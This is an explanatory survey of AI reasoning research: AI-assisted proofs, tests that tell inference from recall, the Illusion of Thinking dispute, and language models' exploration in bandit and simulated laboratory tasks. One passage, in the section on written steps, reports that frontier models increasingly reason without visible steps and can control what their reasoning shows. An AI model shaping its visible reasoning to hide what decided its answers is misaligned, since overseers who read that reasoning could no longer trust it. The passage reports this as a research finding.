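The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows a smooth estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is more Lean than people have ever written.

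The proof is correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day, after volunteers had checked that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept every step of the deduction. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks on all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Mathematicians will take much longer to understand the proof.

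Alpöge gave Claude substantial guidance. In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he was pursuing a combination of two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and steered the work to a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof also relied on analogy. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One argument for that version, by Stepanov, uses multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. According to Alpöge, the solution was a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each mimicking multiplicity. For a sum of length X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, so a sum with a million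 terms would need a chain of a thousand. By this account, Alpöge found the analogy and Claude supplied much of what made it work.

The second result concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each on at most three variables. Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, so each new variable doubles the work. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, even the best method would take exponential time, 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Refuting it required a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

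On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released such a refutation, found by its AI, with a proof in Lean. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

It is harder to tell how much guidance went into OpenAI's version. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a Quanta Magazine article that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. This comparison describes the release as a whole, so the refutation may have taken more than one prompt.

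Both results are strong evidence that models can make long chains of new deductions, because there was no known proof for them to recall. But people had posed both problems long before, and models are less reliable at the separate skill of judging which questions are worth pursuing.

### Telling inference from recall

Most test questions have known answers, and a model may have seen the answer, or a very similar question, in training. Testers can check for this by altering familiar problems. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) reports that Mirzadeh and colleagues found that altering school mathematics problems reduced some models' accuracy by up to 65%. A student who understood the method would mostly cope with such changes.

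Another approach is to change a familiar rule. In ordinary arithmetic 27 + 62 is 89, but in base nine, where each place is worth nine times the one to its right, the answer is 100. A model that carries out the addition can adjust to the new base, while one that relies on familiar sums will tend to answer 89. Wu and colleagues (2024) found that models did substantially worse on counterfactual tasks. People are also slower and less accurate in base nine, so a drop may reflect lack of practice with a method rather than reliance on memorised answers.

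Rao and colleagues invented names for logical operators. BLIF, for example, gives "true" only when its first input is true and its second is false. The prompt defines the operator in a table, and the model has to evaluate a chain such as ((true BLIF false) BLIF false) BLIF true. The first two steps give true and the third gives false. The number of steps is the chain's depth. These are the accuracies of four models, in per cent:

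| Model | Familiar operators, depth 5 | Invented names, depth 5 | Familiar operators, depth 8 | Invented names, depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.5 | 87.5 | 94.5 | 66.5 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Only Llama had serious difficulty with the invented operators. To test whether the names or the rules caused the difficulty, Rao and colleagues included an operator called ZENT, which is the familiar "exclusive or" (true when exactly one input is true) under a new name. Llama scored 96% on ZENT at depth 8, so its difficulty came mainly from the less common rules.

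A model can be equally accurate on two tasks while using different methods. At depth 5, GPT-4o answered chains of the familiar operators AND and OR with a single token, but wrote more than 335 tokens for each of the renamed operators. At depth 2, it often answered the harder operators briefly too, and did badly. For TARN, which is true only when both inputs are false, it wrote about five tokens at depth 2 and was right 36% of the time, but at depth 3 it wrote 321 tokens and was right 98% of the time. So GPT-4o could make the inference but didn't always work through it.

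### Whether the answer exists before the reasoning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, sorted 24 benchmarks by whether most questions mainly require recalling a fact or deriving something new. On four of these benchmarks, they recorded three small models' activations just before the models answered, and trained a simple classifier to predict the correct option from those activations.

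On two benchmarks about biomedical and scientific facts, the classifier often picked out the right option. On two benchmarks of logic and mathematics, its accuracy for two of the three models was barely higher than always guessing the most common letter would give, and for Qwen2.5-7B it was modestly higher. One would expect this if a model can retrieve a fact while it reads the question but has to derive a logical conclusion afterwards. However, the classifier can detect only certain simple patterns, so the answer might have been present in a form it could not detect.

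Wang and colleagues also compared 16 models with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The instruction raised reasoning scores in 14 models, and the average improvement was statistically significant. Knowledge scores rose in only nine models, with no significant change overall. That makes sense, because writing more steps can't supply a fact the model never learned.

One stress test replaces the correct option in a multiple-choice question with "none of the above", which then becomes the right answer. A model that works out the answer should find that it is missing from the list. Accuracy fell sharply on the science questions in all six models tested, and on the mathematics questions in most of them. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the fall for some models but didn't remove it. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option did little harm to accuracy. The models therefore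 depended at least partly on seeing the correct answer in the list, although some of the fall may come from a learned tendency to avoid "none of the above".

Internal signals need similar checks. The share of near-zero activations in the early layers seemed at first to distinguish the benchmarks. Much of that pattern disappeared when Wang and colleagues ended every question with the same word, "Answer:", and they found no significant difference between knowledge and reasoning tasks. They present their remaining findings as associations and don't claim to have found separate mechanisms.

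### Correct steps and wrong answers

A model can reason correctly and still give the wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors on the 450 chains of depth 7 in the operator test, and every written step was correct in all 31. Rao and colleagues found the same pattern in a second run, where a program confirmed that each of 34 faulty responses computed "true" at the last step and then gave "false" as the answer.

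When Rao and colleagues made the model look up the relevant row of the table and write down the result at every step, it made no errors on the 300 problems of the second run. They also showed the model the 31 original responses in new conversations and asked what the last step had computed. It read the value correctly every time. They conclude that the reasoning was sound and the failure came when the model stated its answer.

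Alternatively, the written steps may not have determined the answer, because something else could have biased the model towards "false" while it wrote them. The fresh conversations show that the steps contain the right value, but not that the model used them. The problem was also narrow, since Claude Sonnet 4 made no errors on the invented names at depth 8, and o3-mini was nearly perfect throughout. A related failure, in which a model reasons correctly and then takes a poor action, matters more for agents because their actions have consequences.

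Liu and colleagues separated the parts of reasoning by supplying some of them. To name the mayor of the city where a novel's author was born, for instance, a model has to find the author, then the birthplace, then the mayor. In one setting, Liu and colleagues provided the smaller questions and their answers, and the model only had to say which step depends on which. In another, they provided the smaller questions and some paragraphs of text, and the model had to supply the links, the answers and the supporting paragraphs. Scores run from 0 to 1:

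| Task | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking steps, with answers supplied | 0.809 | 0.963 | 0.985 |
| Linking steps, while also answering them | 0.970 | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| Answering the steps | 0.504 | 0.465 | 0.419 |
| Choosing the supporting paragraphs | 0.706 | 0.763 | 0.795 |

The linking score rose from 0.809 in the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.985 in the 32-billion-parameter model, while the answering score fell from 0.504 to 0.419. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a dissociation, in which the two abilities don't improve together as models get larger.

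The table supports a much smaller improvement in linking than the headline figures suggest. The smallest model's score of 0.809 is partly an artefact of the prompt. The model tended to copy the layout of an example and left nearly half its graphs disconnected, but it scored about 0.92 with a different prompt. When the models also had to answer the steps, the smallest and largest linked them equally well.

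The fall in answer scores may partly reflect the scoring method, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, so a correct but longer answer loses points. The larger Qwen models chose the right supporting paragraphs more often even as their answer scores fell. GPT-5 was among the best at choosing evidence but scored only 0.468 on answers. Either these models misread the right passage, or they worded good answers differently from the reference. Letting the 32-billion-parameter model reason before responding raised its answer score to 0.579.

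A comparison between model families is more convincing. When the models had to do both tasks, Llama-3.1-70B scored higher than Qwen3-32B on answers (0.625 to 0.419) but lower on links (0.909 to 0.970). A single reasoning score would hide that difference, although the scoring problem may exaggerate it.

When Liu and colleagues gave the models only the original question and the paragraphs, the models often failed at planning the steps. Llama-3.1-70B recovered 78% of the correct links on two-step questions but 34% on four-step ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's recovery rate fell less, from 92% to 81%.

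### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025 researchers at Apple argued that reasoning models had a more basic limit. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for 10 disks.

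The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that the models couldn't carry out exact procedures consistently or develop reasoning that generalised.

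Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short reply written with Claude Opus, made two main objections. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three under the rules, so every model scored zero on them. The models also had to list every Tower of Hanoi move within an output limit, and some wrote that they were cutting the list short. When Lawsen instead asked for a program to print the moves for 15 disks, the models could write one.

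The objection that some puzzles were impossible is decisive for those puzzles. The output limit of about 64,000 tokens explains only some of the other failures. If each move takes ten tokens, a list of moves for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens and can't fit. But a list for 10 disks needs only about 10,000, and models were already failing at that size.

Small slips could account for much of the rest. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would complete all 1,023 moves in only 36% of attempts. Its reasoning would seem to have collapsed even though its error rate per move had stayed the same.

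Later work partly supports both sides. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) found that models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable puzzles, but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) then solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system prompted a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for one move at a time and used voting among repeated answers to catch mistakes.

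That system's designers supplied the strategy, so its success is evidence that it can execute a method reliably, not that it can discover one. Current agents can usually run code, so they can write a short program for the Tower of Hanoi instead of listing the moves themselves. The original experiment is still a useful measure of how long a model can follow a procedure unaided. It was also used to argue that models can't sustain long chains of valid reasoning, but the proofs of autumn 2026 refuted that argument.

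### Deduction, induction and abduction compared

Scores for different kinds of inference are only roughly comparable, because the tests also differ in difficulty, required knowledge and marking. Results are strongest for deduction, including near-perfect scores on contest mathematics and machine-checked proofs of two important theorems. This fits how developers train reasoning models, since mathematics and programming offer many problems with checkable answers.

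Induction is now nearly as strong on small, self-contained puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2, but it was weaker on messier material, at least in the models of 2025. In CL-bench, models did worse when they had to discover a pattern in data or work within a simulation than when the supplied documents stated the rules. This comparison is fairer than one between separate benchmarks because the same models did both kinds of task, though the tasks may still have differed in difficulty.

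Abduction gives the most uneven results. In medical diagnosis, for example, a doctor looks for the illness that best explains the symptoms. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) tested an AI system and generalist physicians on simulated cases in which they could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. But Claude Opus 4.6 did badly on AutumnBench's change-detection test, where the best explanation of an odd event is that a rule has changed.

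Part of the gap may come from the model's age. Another likely reason is that medicine already has a large written catalogue of possible explanations, so diagnosis is mostly choosing among them and gathering evidence that tells them apart. In a new grid world, the player has to invent the explanations. If that is right, a high score in diagnosis is weak evidence of how well a model would explain something nobody has described before.

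### What the written steps leave out

A model's written steps are an incomplete record of its reasoning. GPT-4o gave one-token answers to chains of AND and OR without writing any steps, and the reward in training usually depends on the answer rather than on a full account of how the model reached it.

Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. So a tester who sees no written inference can't conclude that the model made none, and a tidy argument may omit whatever settled the answer. Tests with altered problems or invented rules don't have this weakness, because they measure what a model can work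 out whether or not it writes down the steps. They are less useful for locating an error, and the institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

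## Choosing when outcomes must be discovered by trying

Tests of reasoning usually supply all the evidence at the start. At work, an agent often has to collect evidence itself, and each action it uses to find something out is one it can't use on an option it already knows to be good. At the two-button machine, the ninth press was easy to choose because the most profitable press was also the most informative. Researchers use the multi-armed bandit problem to study the harder case, where the most profitable action and the most informative one differ.

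### Bandits and regret

The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". An agent faces several arms, and each arm pays random rewards with a fixed average that the agent doesn't know. On each turn the agent pulls one arm and sees its reward. It can exploit, by pulling the arm with the best results so far, or explore, by pulling another arm to learn more about it. The two-button machine would be a two-armed bandit if each button had its own fixed chance of paying, whatever the player had pressed before.

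Testers measure performance by regret, the reward an agent loses by not choosing the best arm from the start. *DORA Explorer* (2026) gives the standard formula, which researchers average over many runs:

R = T × μ* − (μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T))

T is the number of pulls, μ* is the mean reward of the best arm, μ(a₁) is the mean reward of the arm the agent chose on its first pull, μ(a₂) is that of the arm it chose on its second, and so on. Suppose the left button pays 0.7 coins on average and the right one 0.5, and an agent presses left 70 times and right 30 times. Its regret is 70 − (49 + 15), or 6 coins. The formula uses the true means, not the coins the agent received, so a lucky streak on the worse button doesn't lower its regret.

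An agent that always presses the right-hand button loses 0.2 coins per press, or 20 coins after 100 presses and 2,000 after 10,000. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) cites a 2002 result by Auer that with good methods, regret can grow with only the logarithm of the number of presses, so going from 100 presses to 10,000 would roughly double it. No method can beat logarithmic growth in the long run, because an agent has to keep trying the worse button now and then to be sure that it is worse.

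### The upper-confidence-bound rule

The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, achieves this slow growth. It gives each arm a score and pulls the arm with the highest:

score = mean reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of pulls so far and n is the number of times the agent has pulled this particular arm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the agent tries the arm and slowly grows while the agent ignores it. After ten pulls, two arms might look like this:

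| Arm | Tries | Mean so far | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 1.36 |
| B | 2 | 0.50 | 1.52 | 2.02 |

Although A has paid better, the rule tries B because two tries are weak evidence about B. If B then paid nothing twice in a row, its score would fall to 1.36 and A's would rise to 1.39, so the rule would go back to A. An arm with no tries has an unlimited bonus, so the rule begins by trying every arm once.

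UCB is a demanding comparison for a language model, and doing worse than UCB reflects poorly on the model because the algorithm takes only a few lines of code and needs no knowledge of the world.

### Greedy choices and the knowing-doing gap

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 to find out why language models often do badly on bandits. The prompt described a room of coloured buttons and listed the earlier presses and their rewards. Each model had 50 presses.

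The most widespread failing was greediness. With ten buttons, the smallest model (2 billion parameters) tried 40% of them, and the two larger ones (9 and 27 billion) tried 65%. After about ten presses, the models hardly tried anything new and favoured the best button they knew. If the best button was equally likely to be any of the ten, the larger models never pressed it on about a third of the machines. When the models did not write out their reasoning, all three tried only a quarter of the buttons.

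The smallest model also had a frequency bias, meaning that it repeated whichever action appeared most often in its context, even if that action earned little reward. When Schmied and colleagues filled the context with repeats of one button press, this model chose that button 96% of the time, while the largest model chose it 14% of the time.

The third failing was the knowing-doing gap, in which a model works out the right action and then takes another. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB rule, calculate each button's score and act on the result. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. But even then it usually chose greedily, picking the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. The greedy share of these cases is 64% in the paper's introduction but 58% in its detailed results, where the model picked the right button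 in only 21%.

The greedy choice can differ from the right one only when the right one is a button the model has never pressed. Much of this gap may therefore be the same greediness, which persists even after the model writes down a reason to overcome it. The percentages also include repeats of the same mistake, because an agent that ignores one untried button for 40 turns adds 40 failures.

*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three buttons on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model got the calculation right only 13.7% of the time and acted on it in 41.6% of those cases, so it failed more often at calculating than at acting on a correct calculation.

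A gap between beliefs and actions can also appear when there is nothing left to explore. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a fully visible grid. They estimated the model's beliefs about its situation from its activations, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. They calculated how much value each action lost compared with the best action under those beliefs. This loss averaged 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. The model's estimated beliefs became less precise after reasoning, so better knowledge of its position doesn't explain the improvement.

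The first of those figures is unreliable, because the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of the model's immediate actions, and random guessing among four moves would get 25%. The clearest evidence is a few individual failures. In three that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and still chose it.

### Training a model to explore

When Schmied and colleagues had software try every button once at the start for the largest Gemma model, the model's regret came close to UCB's. The model could choose sensibly among buttons it had evidence about, so its main weakness was gathering that evidence.

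Training the two smaller models with reinforcement learning on the rewards from the machines reduced both models' regret and narrowed the knowing-doing gap. The smallest model tried about 40% of ten buttons before training and about 50% after, or 70% when training added a bonus point for pressing an untried button. Its frequency bias weakened but didn't disappear. Even after training, the models explored less well than standard bandit algorithms.

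A strategy can have low average regret and still be risky. Suppose one agent has a regret of 10 in every run, while another has a regret of 5 in most runs but 100 in one run out of 20, because it gives up on the best arm after a bad start. The second agent has the lower average, 9.75. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in two small Qwen 2.5 models. After training, the models roughly matched UCB's average regret, even in runs six times as long as those in training, but they stopped exploring early more often than before. Some models trained to imitate UCB even beat it on average by becoming greedier than UCB.

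Adding randomness does not replace training. Developers can raise a model's temperature, a setting that makes its output less predictable. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested models on two-armed bandits and found that raising the temperature mainly changed how their behaviour looked, while their underlying strategy stayed rigid. An agent that picks an arm at random learns something from it, but it doesn't direct its tries to the arms it knows least about.

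Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, and the versions in these experiments are small, so their scores are a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 perform. Later models still had the problem to some extent. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple programs that explored first and exploited later beat language models on every task at every budget. One task was to find the highest point of a hidden landscape, and models often settled early on a lower peak and spent most of their remaining tries around it.

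### When the options have names

Unlike a bandit algorithm, a language model processes the names of the options it chooses between. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) measured the effect of these names using three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the main comparison the rewards didn't vary, so trying each option once was enough to find the best. The names were random strings in one version and "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" in another. In a misleading version, the best option was called "Lowest" and the worst "Highest".

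The table gives regret on a scale from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. Choosing at random would score 0.5.

| Agent | Random strings | Helpful rank names | Misleading rank names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Starting with an option called "Highest" is reasonable, but never checking the others is a mistake, since that would have taken only two turns. When OLMo had to recommend clothes, misleading rank names led it to choose the worst option every time, for a regret of 1.00. Gemini mostly matched UCB, but its regret on the clothes task rose from 0.07 with helpful item names to 0.56 with misleading ones.

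The models also explored much more when Austin and colleagues made the average rewards negative (−25, −50 and −75), even though the differences between the options stayed the same. This is presumably because negative numbers in ordinary text usually mean that something has gone wrong. Warning the models that names might mislead them tended to reduce regret when the names were misleading and increase it when they were helpful, though the effect varied a lot.

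With only ten runs per condition, small differences in the table mean little, but a rise from 0.00 to 0.79 is large. Stronger models may be less easily misled. In Learn2Play Bench, agents improved even at games with deliberately odd rules.

Meaningful names can also help. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately. Language models helped to explore large sets of options with meaningful names because they could suggest good candidates. All the models did worse than a simple linear regression at exploiting data they already had, though reasoning models showed the most promise.

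### Sixty noisy measurements

Laboratories face a version of the bandit problem with far more options than they can test. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, built a simulated protein laboratory, Wellocate, to see how language models use a fixed number of measurements. Each candidate is a string of four letters from a 20-letter alphabet, so there are 160,000 candidates, each with a hidden true value. The agent orders four measurements in each of 15 rounds, 60 in all, and then nominates one candidate. The agent's score is that candidate's true value.

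Only 7% of candidates work. If the agent orders a measurement of one that doesn't, the environment rejects the order and the agent has to choose a replacement. After three rejected replacements, the agent loses that measurement. About 15% of valid orders fail at random. The rest return the true value plus an error of about 7.3%. With errors of that size, single readings rank two candidates worth 8.0 and 7.7 incorrectly more than a third of the time. Testing a candidate again reduces the error but uses a measurement that could have gone to a new candidate.

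Karim and Keon divide an agent's shortfall into two losses:

shortfall = (best candidate that exists − best candidate measured) + (best candidate measured − candidate nominated)

The first bracket is the exploration loss, and the second is the selection loss. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) had earlier split missing reward in a similar way.

For comparison, Karim and Keon wrote three simple programs. The guessing rule tries one-letter changes to its best candidate and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round. The model-guided rule also estimates from its readings how much each letter adds, and spends its last three rounds re-testing its top four. The informed rule works like the guessing rule but knows which candidates work, an advantage that the language models didn't have. These are the results on an artificial landscape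 called the grid, where the best candidate is worth 8.76:

| Agent | Measurements spent on re-tests | Exploration loss | Selection loss | True value of final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 1.04 | 0.02 | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 1.02 | 0.12 | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 0.93 | 0.16 | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 7.69 |
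| Guessing rule | 24% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 7.87 |

The model-guided rule reached 7.93 and the informed rule 8.00. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same, for opposite reasons. Flash measured very few candidates but hardly ever picked the wrong one from among them. Pro searched about as widely as the guessing rule, but in 78% of its runs it nominated a candidate it had measured only once.

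The models did only modestly worse than the guessing rule on the grid, and the division into two losses is more informative than the ranking. Every run starts from a known candidate worth 6.87, so the guessing rule gained 0.99 and the models gained between 0.75 and 0.89. Karim and Keon chose the rule's number of re-tests after seeing which number worked best. With no re-tests, the rule averaged 7.71, which is within the models' range.

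Three of the models spent most of their budget on re-tests. To find out why, Karim and Keon gave them three aids. A running summary of the readings and a note on how the landscape works each changed the re-testing share by at most five percentage points. The third aid, the Menu, listed ten untried candidates close to the agent's best ones, ranked by a simple model of the agent's readings. It cut the re-testing share by 18 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 26 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31 for DeepSeek V3.1.

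Karim and Keon conclude that these models re-test because they run short of new candidates worth trying. A separate one-round test supports this. The same three models were told that the readings were exact, so a repeat could reveal nothing, but they still used between 24% and 56% of their orders on repeats. However, the models may have been able to think of more candidates. The environment rejected 72% of the new ones they proposed, about the same as the guessing rule's 74%, but they proposed far fewer and kept re-testing even when rejections carried no penalty.

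On the grid, the Menu led agents to better candidates but made their selection worse. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, the two effects nearly cancelled out. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose problem was selection, Karim and Keon replayed each run, using the last round to re-test the agent's top three candidates. This recovered only about 23% of its selection loss, because by then the agent had dozens of candidates with one reading each.

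### Results on real proteins

The same agents also searched published measurements of two proteins, GB1 and PhoQ. Karim and Keon replaced the amino acid names with arbitrary letters to keep the agents from relying on memory. When they left the real names in GB1, Opus 4.7 named the best variant in the first round of 11 out of 20 runs, which would be very unlikely if it hadn't remembered the data.

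| Agent | GB1: re-tests | GB1: final pick | PhoQ: re-tests | PhoQ: final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 6.36 | 24% | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 4.90 | 15% | 1.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63% | 4.78 | 63% | 1.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 1.12 | 64% | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96% | 0.84 | 90% | 0.83 |
| Guessing rule | 1% | 6.09 | 1% | 2.05 |

Re-testing has little benefit here because the best protein variants differ by much more than the measurement error. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest of the five models, re-tested about half as much as on the grid, which was a change in the right direction. It also had the best average pick of the five on both proteins. But it nominated the same candidate in 12 of its 30 runs on GB1 and in 14 of 30 on PhoQ, and when Karim and Keon allowed for these repeats, its lead over the guessing rule could have been due to chance.

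The gaps between models are much larger on GB1 than on the grid. Without the Menu, Gemini 2.5 Flash measured an average of 3.9 different candidates per run and DeepSeek V3.1 only 2.4. With the Menu, their final picks rose by more than three units, which closed most of the gap to the guessing rule. The arbitrary letters may explain part of the original failure. They replace meaningful names that a real laboratory would usually keep, and such names helped models suggest candidates in Harris and Slivkins' experiments.

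### Exploring before there is a task

An agent in an unfamiliar place may need to look around before it knows what it will have to do. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put models into three text worlds (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) and gave them up to 100 steps to find out as much as possible, with no other task. For each world, they listed the places, objects and possible actions that a good explorer should discover, and measured an agent's exploration coverage as the share of this list that it found.

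Qwen3-4B covered 28.5% on average before reinforcement learning that rewarded only success at tasks, and 18.8% afterward. With the same training, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 22.2% to 12.6%. In the laboratory, Qwen3-4B stopped exploring after 43 steps on average, compared with 88 before training. Its success at tasks, however, rose from 23.4% to 73.9%. The training seems to have taught the model to head straight for a goal, which is of little use when it has none.

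Larger models explored much better: GPT-4.1 scored 49.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89.5%. When Ye and colleagues gave Opus's findings to an untrained Qwen3-4B, its task success rate rose by 8.6 points. Incomplete exploration can be worse than none, since Qwen3-4B's own findings lowered its success rate by 2.2 points.

The remedy was to mix exploration into the training, with one attempt rewarded for coverage to every five rewarded for completing a task. Ye and colleagues then let the agent explore first, summarise what it had found, and start the task with that summary in its context. These are the success rates of Qwen3-4B:

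| Training | Starting the task at once | Exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

The gains were small compared with the effect of task training, but they were consistent across all three worlds and also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B. Extra steps alone don't explain them, because the model trained only on tasks also had those steps and did slightly worse. The mixed training helped even without a separate exploration phase. In failed attempts, the share of repeated actions fell from 63.4% to 24.9%, and the model recovered from 20.1% of its errors, while the model trained only on tasks recovered from none.

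### What more reasoning changes

The Wellocate results provide little evidence of what models can do when they think hard. Karim and Keon switched reasoning off for Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, and ran GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their lowest reasoning setting. At least half of Sol's calls had no reported reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro typically used only 240 tokens, although it used more than 16,000 on 35 calls.

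In a side experiment, Karim and Keon gave Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a medium amount of reasoning. Re-testing fell by 7 to 12 points and the models measured more candidates, but their final picks got worse, mainly because they found worse candidates. Karim and Keon did not run this test on Sol, and none of the agents had tools or a harness that could keep a running model of the landscape.

Bandit studies have found clearer benefits from reasoning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, gave models the same bandits that people had played in earlier experiments. They described each player's choices with a formula in which the chance of choosing arm k is proportional to:

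exp(β × (Qₖ + φSₖ + ρ × repeat))

Qₖ is the player's estimated reward for the arm, Sₖ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and "repeat" is 1 if the player chose the arm last time and 0 otherwise. A high φ means directed exploration, in which the player seeks out uncertain arms, much as UCB does. A low β means random exploration, in which the player's choices depend less on these quantities. ρ measures the habit of repeating a choice.

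With two arms and ten turns, more reasoning generally made the models' exploration more directed and less random. At high effort, OpenAI's o3-mini sought out uncertain arms even more than people did. In a harder bandit task, the average rewards of four arms drifted over 300 turns, so an arm that was poor early on could become the best. Reasoning also helped in this task and brought some models' regret close to the human level, but Zhang and colleagues found that the models still directed their exploration much less effectively than people.

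Those models date from 2024 and 2025. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for newer models on a synthetic probability task. Medium reasoning effort cut GPT-5.5's regret from 0.029 to 0.005 in one set of results and from 0.034 to 0.021 in another, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's regret hardly changed. Regret on this task compares a choice with the best one under the correct probabilities, so it measures selection more than exploration.

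Nobody appears to have published a bandit test of the leading models of late 2026 at full reasoning effort. The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 require exploration, but scores on them also depend on learning and reasoning. A standard bandit might no longer be much of a test for an agent that can run code, since even Gemma 2 could write out the UCB rule and a program could easily apply it. The agent would still have to recognise that it faced a bandit. In the semantic-bandit experiments, OLMo struggled to explore at all unless the prompt identified the task as a bandit.

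## Choosing among described options and over long tasks

An agent at a bandit has to find out what each option pays. In many other decisions it already has a description of the options, such as the odds and prizes of a lottery, and only has to weigh them. Economists usually judge these choices by expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

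EU(a) = Σ p(x | a) × u(x), summed over every outcome x

The best action a is the one with the highest sum of p(x | a)u(x) over all possible outcomes x. Here p(x | a) is the probability of outcome x if the agent takes action a, and u(x) is the outcome's utility, meaning how much the agent values it.

### A sure 40 coins or a toss for 100

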